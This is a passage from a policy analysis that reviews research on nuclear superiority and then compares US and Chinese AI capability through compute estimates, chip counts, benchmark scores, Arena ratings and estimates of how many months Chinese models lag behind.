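|---|---|
| As Kroenig published it | 0.003 |
| With the 26 pairs grouped correctly | 0.039 |
| With a stronger correction for the small sample | 0.072 |

The estimated effect of superiority is the same in all three rows and only the uncertainty about it grows, so the corrections do not show that superiority has no effect. They do show how little evidence there is. Under the less demanding correction, the result is no longer statistically significant at the usual threshold if either the Afghanistan crisis of 1979 or the dispute over Soviet fighter aircraft for Nicaragua is removed.

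Higgins and colleagues also questioned which cases belonged in the data. France had no usable nuclear weapons during the Berlin Wall crisis of 1961, and the CIA thought Israel had none during the Six Day War of 1967. Nobody could be sure whether India or Pakistan had the larger arsenal, since estimates ranged from almost no weapons to 90 for India and from 24 to 90 for Pakistan. In a simple comparison, superiority was significantly associated with victory only if India was counted as the superior side.

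When they tested the ability to retaliate after an attack instead, they found a steadier association with victory. This fits Jervis's idea of a threshold better than it fits Kroenig's theory. However, they warned that the sample was too small for strong conclusions, and that caution applies to their own result as much as to Kroenig's.

In the same issue of *International Organization*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001 and found that nuclear superiority did not make them more likely to succeed. For example, American threats failed against Panama in 1989, Iraq in 1990–91 and Serbia in 1999, although the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and its opponents had none. Sechser and Fuhrmann used a larger sample than Kroenig but asked a different question. Hardly anyone would have expected the United States to use nuclear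 weapons over Panama, so these failures are weak evidence about a crisis between two nuclear powers.

The choice of measure could also change Kroenig's result. Five of his crises set the United States against the Soviet Union between 1973 and 1984: the Yom Kippur War, Angola, Afghanistan, the NATO exercise Able Archer and Nicaragua. By Levy's figures, the United States led in strategic warheads throughout those years and the Soviet Union led in equivalent TNT. Switching between these measures would reverse which country counts as superior in five of the 26 pairs. Since removing one crisis can make the result insignificant, reversing five could easily strengthen or eliminate it.

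Logan made the general objection that warhead counts leave out much of what makes a nuclear force capable. Kyungwon Suh has since compiled data that, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated megatons of nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* (2026), cover every nuclear-armed state and include deliverable warheads, equivalent megatonnage and the K factor. These data make other tests possible, but they do not increase the number of crises available to study.

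Studies of crises may also miss disputes in which a leader expected to lose and gave way before a crisis began. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, argue that the opponents who do reach a crisis tend to be well matched in strength and commitment. If so, the balance could matter a great deal and still fail to predict who wins. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* suggests looking at threats that surprise the target. Such a target has had no chance to avoid the confrontation, so nuclear capabilities should influence the outcome.

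Consistent with this account, *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* reports that superiority was associated with victory when the two arsenals were similar in size but not when one was far larger. A much weaker state will usually concede early, so if it enters a crisis, it probably believes its survival is at stake. Kroenig reported that his result held after he controlled for how states enter crises, but with only 26 pairs, that control depends heavily on its assumptions.

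### Measuring a balance among three powers

All these measures compare two sides, but in 2023 a bipartisan congressional commission, whose members included Kroenig, concluded that the United States needed a larger or different nuclear force because it faced both Russia and China. Its argument resembled the Soviet case for equal security, which also counted more than one potential enemy.

Three countries cannot each match the other two combined unless none of them has any weapons, because the total of all three forces would have to equal twice itself. If each had 1,550 warheads, the old New START limit, each would face 3,100. Krepinevich expected China to have roughly 1,550 by the mid-2030s and concluded that the United States could then no longer maintain parity with both Russia and China.

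He also described a future in which larger arsenals would ease this problem. If the United States and China each had 10,000 deployed weapons and Russia stayed at about 1,550, the United States would have 87 percent of its rivals' combined total instead of 50 percent. The ratio would be better for the United States, although its two rivals would have more than 11,000 weapons instead of 3,100.

Exchange calculations also become more complicated with three countries instead of two. The number of possible first strikes by one country against another rises from two to six, and two countries could also act together against the third. The analyst has to decide what a country outside the initial exchange does. If the United States and Russia each used most of their weapons against the other, China would have the largest residual force without firing anything.

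Russia and China also differ as targets. Russia has about a tenth of China's population and a much smaller industrial base. Under McNamara's old standard of a fifth of the population, the United States would have to threaten about twice as many people in China as live in all of Russia. The same American force could therefore meet the standard against Russia and fail it against China, even if the two rivals had identical arsenals.

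Krepinevich would also include conventional precision missiles and cyber weapons, because they might disable nuclear forces or their command systems. He judged that the United States was ahead in both. But satellites cannot count cyber weapons, and no great power has used them in a strategic war, so he relied largely on judgment to assess them. Russian and Chinese officials appeared to rate the American advantage even higher than he did.

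## Compute as a measure of the US–China AI balance

Compute, the capacity available for training and running AI models, has become the usual numerical measure of the AI balance. Analysts cannot count AI models from satellite images, but the models run on chips, and analysts can estimate how many chips a country has from factory output, customs records and photographs of data centres. Recent estimates all put the United States well ahead of China, but the ratios range between about 3.5 to 1 and 31 to 1, largely because analysts count different things.

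Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies make do with a mix of Chinese chips, foreign chips bought legally or smuggled, and chips rented in data centres abroad. Each kind is hard to count for a different reason.

### Converting chips to a common unit

A national figure takes four steps:

1. Estimate how many chips of each type there are.
2. Multiply each number by the chip's speed relative to a standard chip, usually the H100, which the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022.
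3. Leave out chips that are in storage or in data centres not yet running.
4. Decide which chips belong to which country, and add them up.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains the usual unit of compute, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of an H100. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a data page from a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, lists one Chinese site at 81,000 H100e, or 1.60 × 10²⁰ operations per second. One H100e is therefore about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

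Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, makes the Ascend 950, which performs 1 × 10¹⁵ of these operations per second, or about 0.51 H100e. The older Ascend 910C scores 0.76 H100e. Huawei probably made the newer chip smaller so that its Chinese manufacturer could produce more chips without defects. The table applies these scores to Epoch AI's estimate of the chips Huawei will produce in 2026.

| Chip | Number | H100e each | Total H100e |
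|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 383,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.76 | 327,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 163,000 |
| All | 1,500,000 | 0.58 on average | 873,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000 H100e. It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100e, or 3.9 per chip. Nvidia's lead is about 4 to 1 in chips and 26 to 1 in H100e. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) rounds the second ratio to 25.

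### What the unit leaves out

A chip's peak arithmetic speed is only part of its performance. In Epoch AI's figures, the ratio between Nvidia's B300 and Huawei's Ascend 950DT is different for almost every property. The last two rows use rough prices of $40,000 for the B300 and an assumed $20,000 for the 950DT.

| Measure | B300 | Ascend 950DT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second | 13.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 6.8 to 1 |
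| 8-bit operations per second | about 5 × 10¹⁵ | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 5 to 1 |
| Memory bandwidth, in terabytes per second | 8 | 4 | 2 to 1 |
| 4-bit operations per second for each dollar | 0.34 × 10¹² | 0.10 × 10¹² | 3.4 to 1 |
| Memory bandwidth for each dollar, in gigabytes per second | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 to 1 |

The first two rows differ because the B300 gains more speed than the Ascend from switching to 4-bit numbers, which are less precise but quicker to process. A comparison based on 8-bit operations leaves out this advantage.

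Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory. It matters most when a model is writing an answer, because the chip has to read the model's parameters repeatedly. Slow memory does less harm when the model is reading the user's question, which takes more arithmetic per byte of data. The two versions of the Ascend 950 have the same H100e score, but the 950DT has 2.5 times the bandwidth of the 950PR, which Huawei designed for reading questions. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia's lead in 2026 output would be nearly 200 to 1 in arithmetic but 71 to 1 in bandwidth.

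Networking narrows the gap further, at least on paper. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips so that all can communicate at full speed at once, while Huawei already sells one that links 384 and plans one with 8,192. But in the planned system, distant chips must share connections that may become congested. Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how much this matters.

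Software widens the gap further, because Huawei's programming tools are much less mature than Nvidia's and developers get less of the chip's peak speed. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicted that Chinese developers would keep preferring Western chips for training where they could get them. Chinese chips have done better at running finished models. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that they already run some popular models and are beginning to power training runs.

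In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that compares how well hardware runs models, accounting for memory and communication between chips. Such an index should reflect Huawei's memory and networks more fairly, but national estimates still mostly use H100e.

Official Chinese figures use another unit, the exaflop, which is 10¹⁸ operations per second. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) cites a national target of 300 exaflops for 2025, measured with 32-bit numbers. An H100 performs about 67 × 10¹² 32-bit operations per second, so the target equals about 4.5 million H100s. A reader who mistook the target for 8-bit operations would get only about 150,000 H100s.

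### Built, filled and running

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much the third step can matter. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) starts with satellite photographs of the cooling equipment. The type, size and number of the units show how much heat a building can remove, and therefore how much power its computers can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts.

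Epoch AI multiplied this capacity by 76 percent, the reported share of racks in the area that are occupied, to get about 216 megawatts. One of the four buildings had not opened, so the total in operation was 170 megawatts. Cottier and Bye judged that the other three were operating, based on signs such as water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured streaks that moving fans had left in an image.

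They then used Huawei's sales from about four months earlier to estimate which chips were inside Horinger. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 chips of an older type, which together equal 81,000 H100e. That is about 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2.

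This comparison covers one site in each country. Horinger had used only about 11 percent of the 910Cs Huawei had sold, and Cottier and Bye thought two other Chinese sites might be slightly larger. If China spreads its chips over more sites than the United States does, comparing the largest sites exaggerates the national gap.

A shortage of electricity can also keep chips out of use. Dan Wang writes in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, Hoover Institution, November 2026) that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020 and the United States about 200. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists grid capacity among the tightening limits on American data centres, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* suggests that China may be better placed to expand. If American companies cannot power all the chips they buy, a count of chips delivered overstates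 their lead. China's advantage in electricity helps it little for now, because it is short of chips rather than power.

Another way to estimate compute in use is to work backwards from demand. ChinaTalk estimated how many chips Chinese AI services would need if the chips were busy 55 percent of the time, then added about 128,000 H100e for training, for a total of 558,000 H100e. Assuming that only 20 percent of the whole fleet was in use, with the rest idle, in transit or in reserve, raised the estimate to 2.8 million. At 40 percent, the fleet would be half that size. This method includes rented and smuggled chips without having to find them, but the result depends heavily on a utilisation rate that nobody outside the companies knows.

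### Comparing the estimates

Wang puts American compute at roughly seven times China's but gives no source or method. In *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found a ratio of about 8 to 1 in national use and about 10 to 1 between the five largest developers on each side. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses 9 to 1 for the two countries and about 3.5 to 1 for a leading American developer and its Chinese counterpart. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, projected that China would own less than 5 percent as much compute as the United States in 2026.

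| Estimate | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Parrack | One leading developer on each side | 3.5 to 1 |
| Wang, in Freedom Frequency | National capacity | 7 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress | Compute in national use | 8 to 1 |
| Parrack | National compute | 9 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress | Five largest developers on each side | 10 to 1 |
| Cottier and Bye | Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 to 1 |
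| King | Compute each country owns | More than 20 to 1 |
| Epoch AI | Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | 26 to 1 |

An earlier estimate by IFP was even higher. IFP estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 if Washington banned all chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. This ratio covers only the compute added in one year, so the ratio between the two countries' totals would change slowly. For example, if the United States began the year with 80 units and China with 10, adding 31 and 1 would raise the ratio between their totals only from 8 to 1 to about 10 to 1.

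Chip output is also a poor measure of how much compute each country has. Nvidia sells its chips around the world, and neither Nvidia nor Huawei is its country's only designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is more than twice what Huawei will produce in the whole year.

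Chinese AI chips depend on foreign parts. Huawei's 910C used processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, and only about 240,000 of the chips Huawei will make in 2026 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese suppliers as stockpiles of foreign memory run out. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that this share will fall from 5 percent in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027.

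A change in American export policy could add more to China's compute than Huawei's production does. CFR calculated that exporting three million H200 chips to China in one year would give China more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so the shipment would equal about three million H100e, over three times Huawei's output for 2026.

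### Rented and smuggled chips

Renting explains much of the difference between the compute China owns and the compute it uses. Suppose American companies own 100 units and Chinese companies own 5, which is King's ratio of 20 to 1. If Chinese companies rent 6.7 of the American units, the United States has 93.3 left and China has 11.7, or about IFP's ratio of 8 to 1.

Nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent. King's estimates of what they might be renting run from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The Russian trade site ServerNews, citing the *South China Morning Post*, gives 1 million for 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Counting compute by location avoids this uncertainty but leaves out who uses it. The Carnegie Endowment reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, a figure that includes any clusters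 Chinese companies were renting there.

The later forecast may already be out of date. On 15 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), announced a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the export restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that a data centre now needs a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Existing customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or lose access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If most lose access, China's usable compute could fall sharply while the number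 of chips it owns stays the same.

A count of compute in China includes smuggled chips, but only those that analysts can find. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At Horinger, 170 megawatts support 81,000 H100e. At the same rate, 1.5 gigawatts would support about 715,000 H100e, and probably more, because Nvidia's chips use less energy for the same work. If the two power figures cover the same kind of equipment, smuggling has given China at least four-fifths as much compute as Huawei will produce in 2026.

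Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of this gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore appears only in the Chinese figure. The gap shows that servers reach China indirectly, but it does not show that they contain restricted chips.

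The prices are better evidence, because servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far too much for ordinary machines. Nanos and colleagues value this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. But it is impossible to tell from an average price whether the AI chips are restricted or permitted. The estimate of 1.5 gigawatts also relies on private data that Nanos and colleagues' firm, SemiAnalysis, sells to subscribers.

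### One developer's share, and what it is for

A national total does not show how much compute any one developer can use to train a model. Parrack's two ratios imply that American compute is divided among more developers. For example, if the leading Chinese developer has a quarter of China's compute, an American developer with 3.5 times as much compute as that developer has about a tenth of the American total.

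Parrack's ratio for single developers is hard to reconcile with IFP's for the top five. If no American developer has more than 3.5 times as much compute as the leading Chinese developer, the top five American developers together have at most 17.5 times as much as that leader. At a ratio of 10 to 1, the top five Chinese developers together would have at most 1.75 times as much as their leader, so the leader would have more than the other four combined. That is possible, but the two estimates may instead rest on different data or compare different companies.

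RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls do more harm to a country's whole AI industry than to any single training run, because a government or a large company can gather enough scarce chips for one important model. That leaves fewer chips for experiments and for serving customers. In ChinaTalk's minimum estimate, training takes only 23 percent of Chinese compute, and the rest runs finished models.

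Parrack argues that this is where a national lead matters most. With nine times as much compute, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers of the same quality. Suppose the United States had 9 units of compute and China had 1. If each used 0.5 units for research, the United States would have 8.5 left for other uses and China 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. This assumes a single American research effort. If three American developers each used as much compute for research as China did, the ratio would fall to 15 to 1.

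### How much does compute decide?

Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank, told Congress that compute was "the single most important input to winning", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. It is reasonable to give compute this much weight because outsiders can estimate it without a company's cooperation, as Cottier and Bye did at Horinger, and because a shortage of it limits what developers can do. Chan testified to a House committee in April 2026 that limited access to compute was holding back Chinese developers, especially start-ups. Anthropic also wants the US government to protect the American lead in compute, though it competes with Chinese developers and would benefit.

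Research speed grows more slowly than compute. Parrack estimates that a developer with 3.5 times as much compute would do research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5. By that rule, nine times the compute would make research about three times as fast.

The main objection is that developers can learn to do more with fewer chips. Chan describes several methods that Chinese developers use, such as mixture-of-experts models, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of the model's many parts. A model that uses a tenth of its parameters at a time needs about a tenth of the arithmetic of an ordinary model of the same size. Chinese models trail American ones by months, a much smaller gap than ratios of 7 or 9 to 1 might suggest. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* adds that Chinese policymakers care more about efficiency and adoption than about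 racing to build the most powerful system.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* replies that new methods leak quickly between companies and countries, that the United States is probably ahead in them anyway, and that finding them takes compute for experiments. This is a good answer to the claim that China can out-invent the United States, but a weaker one to the claim that efficiency helps the side with fewer chips. Suppose training an AI to have a certain ability takes 1,000 units of compute in January and, with better methods, 300 in December. A country with 400 units can have that ability by December, even if its rival has 4,000 and uses the same methods.

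Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, weakens the link between compute and model quality in another way, because the weaker developer benefits from compute that its rival paid for. Wang thinks distillation helped Chinese developers stay close to American ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists it with smuggled and rented chips as one of three supports that American companies and officials moved to cut off in November 2026. But distillation only reduces the compute needed to train a model. A company that copies a rival's abilities this way still needs as many chips to serve a hundred million users as it would if its model were original.

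## Comparing the best American and Chinese models

Outsiders can only estimate how much compute China has, but they can test its models, because developers sell access to them or publish them for anyone to download. Analysts express the gap between these models and the best American ones as a difference in test scores, a difference in ratings from head-to-head comparisons, or a lag in months. Figures for the American lead published in 2026 included 2.7 percent, 18 points and eight months.

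### Test scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a model's score is usually the share it completes correctly. The gap between two models is the difference between their scores. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), ran nine benchmarks on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by then. The table compares DeepSeek's model with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

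| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| Abstract puzzles | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 97% | 3 |
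| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% | 0 |

The gap averages 14 points across the nine tests, or 20 if each of the five fields counts equally. On the science and mathematics tests alone, the gap is about 3 points.

The mathematics gaps are small partly because those tests are saturated, meaning that both models solve nearly every problem. CAISI therefore used a method from exam statistics that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on the resulting scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times those of DeepSeek's model. If DeepSeek's model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 93 percent chance, a gap of 43 percentage points. The gap shrinks to less than 3 percentage points on a task that DeepSeek's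 model has a 97 percent chance of solving, because GPT-5.5's chance is then 99.8 percent.

An overall score can also hide a model's strengths. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 on the same scale, well ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the Chinese model beat it on all three mathematics tests and one of the two science tests.

The most widely quoted overall score comes from Artificial Analysis, a testing company that combines benchmarks using weights it chooses. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that on 8 December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, ranked twelfth with 47. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made all of the top ten models.

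In January the gap was only 4 points, but part of the increase to 18 came from a change in the test. The index's fifth version gives 60 percent of the weight to questions that are not public and 55 percent to complex tasks in which the model works as an agent. Chinese models did worse on these. Over the latest month or so, the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one, which is better evidence that the gap is widening.

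### Head-to-head ratings

On the Arena website, people type in a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of the votes is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives the ratings for March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was rated 1,464. With d = 39, the formula gives 0.556, so voters should prefer the American model in about 56 percent of comparisons.

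The report also describes the gap as 2.7 percent, which is 39 points divided by the Chinese model's rating of 1,464. This percentage means very little, because the formula uses only the difference between two ratings and the zero point is arbitrary. The gap would shrink to 1.6 percent if Arena added 1,000 points to every rating and grow to 8.4 percent if it subtracted 1,000. In either case, voters would still prefer the American model 56 percent of the time. The report's choice of denominator is also inconsistent. It gives the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model as 3.3 percent in one place and 3.4 percent in another, which are the results of dividing the same 49 points by the higher rating and by the lower.

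The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) added to the confusion by reporting that the gap had collapsed to 2.7 percent from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The earlier figures are differences in benchmark scores, so they cannot be compared with the 2.7 percent figure, which is a ratio of Arena ratings.

The gap did narrow a great deal, though. In May 2023, according to Fortune (2026), the best American model had more than 1,300 Arena points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000. A gap that large means voters would prefer the American model at least 85 percent of the time.

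Other percentages evidently measure something else. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a "record-low" 6 percent in June 2026, although the Stanford figure three months earlier was 2.7 percent. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, gave about 3 percent as the lowest on record, although the Arena gap had been 0.4 percent in February 2025.

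Arena votes also record which answer people preferred, and a voter may miss a subtle error in a proof or a program. Two models can therefore be nearly tied on Arena even if one is much better at difficult technical work.

### Months of delay

Measuring the delay in months avoids the problem of arbitrary units. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model's score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks in a similar way to CAISI's scale. It then finds how long ago the best American score was last at or below that level, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the delay averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

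The measured lag depends partly on how the analyst treats the time between releases. Suppose the best American model scores 100 in January, a new one scores 110 in May, and a Chinese model scores 105 in July. The Chinese model is two months behind by Epoch AI's rule, because no American model had reached 105 before May. An analyst who matched it to the January model would call it six months behind, and one who drew a straight line between the two American scores would call it four months behind.

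The choice of tests makes at least as much difference. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own benchmark results put the model level with American models that were two months old. But in its technical paper, as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek conceded a delay of "approximately 3 to 6 months".

The tests disagreed even more about Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026. It ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, and Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the American lead had seemingly shrunk to weeks. A pseudonymous analyst, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated a lag of about a month and a half on that index but about five months on Epoch AI's, using preliminary results. Kimi K3 was strong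 at coding and agent tasks, which make up much of the Artificial Analysis score. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it trailed an American model that was seven months old.

| Estimate | What it compares | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.5 months |
| DeepSeek's benchmark results | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 months |
| DeepSeek's technical paper | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 to 6 months |
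| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity only | 4 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, on Epoch AI's index | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all fields | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best models, average for 2023–25 | 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all fields | 8 months |
| Wang, in Freedom Frequency | Leading developers, November 2026 | 6 to 9 months |

The Chinese company Z.ai released the model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Estimates based on broad sets of tests put the gap at five to eight months, and they deserve more weight than an estimate based on tests a developer selected itself. None of these broader estimates covers MiniMax-M4 or Claude Fable 5.2. Wang gives no method for his figure, but the Artificial Analysis scores for December support his view that the United States is clearly ahead. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (27 November), Ahmed (2026) also gave nine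 months as the upper end.

Converting points into months is unreliable because progress comes in jumps. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points on Epoch AI's index, or four months. But Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate gaining eight points would take almost seven months.

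### Tests that developers can prepare for

Developers can train a model on a benchmark's questions, by accident or on purpose, or on very similar ones. They can also choose which results to publish. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 pointed out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks and none tested cybersecurity, biology or chemistry.

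Tests that developers have not seen are the best check. DeepSeek V4 Pro was seven points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, but 34 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and kept private. The wider gap could come from tuning to the public test, but PortBench may also be harder or test a different skill. CAISI is an American agency assessing a rival's product, so its choices need the same scrutiny. It did commit to its set of tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

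American developers also tune their models to tests. The Stanford report describes criticism of Meta for using specialised versions of Llama 4 to improve its position on leaderboards, though Meta disputed some of the claims. The report also cites research suggesting that training on Arena-style data raises a model's Arena score. Some tests are themselves faulty. One review found that 42 percent of the questions in GSM8K, a popular set of mathematics problems, were invalid.

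The measured gap between models can also depend on how a single test is scored. The British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5, a ratio of 1.7 to 1. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in only one of ten attempts, while the best American models did so in six or seven.

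### Distillation

A Chinese model's score also reflects help from American models if its developer used distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The score doesn't show how much of the model's ability came from distillation rather than the developer's own work. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026).

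This matters most for predictions. If distillation explains much of the progress, Chinese models can follow closely behind American ones but will struggle to pass them, and they will fall back if their developers lose access to American models. By scaling01's measure, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025. Distillation could explain that, but so could tuning models to the index or the fact that it is easier to repeat an advance than to make it first. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, argued that distillation can improve a model only so much, and that Chinese developers' published research contains genuine innovations.

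The United States cracked down on distillation and restricted rented chips in the same month, November 2026, so if Chinese models fall further behind, it will be hard to tell which measure caused it.

### Unreleased models

Public comparisons date a model from its release, although its developer may have been using it for months by then. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Selected organisations got the model on 7 April, and the public got Claude Fable 5, which has a similar score on Epoch AI's index, on about 9 June. Dating this level of ability from February instead of June adds three and a half months to the measured lag of any Chinese model that reaches it. That may overstate the lag, since the February version may not have been finished.

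Chinese developers may hold models back too, but scaling01 thought the effect was larger on the American side, because American developers tested more thoroughly for safety and faced legal uncertainty about releasing models with dangerous abilities. Safeguards also keep the public from using some of a released model's abilities. In the test of Kimi K3's cyber skills, the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results show what those models can do, but an ordinary customer would get less help from them.

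### Cost per task

Most rankings ignore what a model costs to run. A Mozilla report described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* found Chinese models drastically cheaper than American ones, but by December 2026 there were exceptions. Huxiu reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at an average of $1.01 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. If both had the same budget, the gap would probably be more than 15 points.

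Price lists can mislead because a task's cost also depends on how much text the model reads and writes. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text, with a discount for text the model has recently processed. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price.

| Charge | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Million tokens of new input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
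| Million tokens of repeated input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Million tokens of output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Reading 100,000 new tokens and writing 20,000 costs 24 cents with DeepSeek's model and 17 cents with OpenAI's. Rereading a million tokens the model has already processed and writing 20,000 costs 8 cents with DeepSeek's and 17 cents with OpenAI's. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so its figures leave out money spent on failed attempts.

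### Who benefits from an open-weight model

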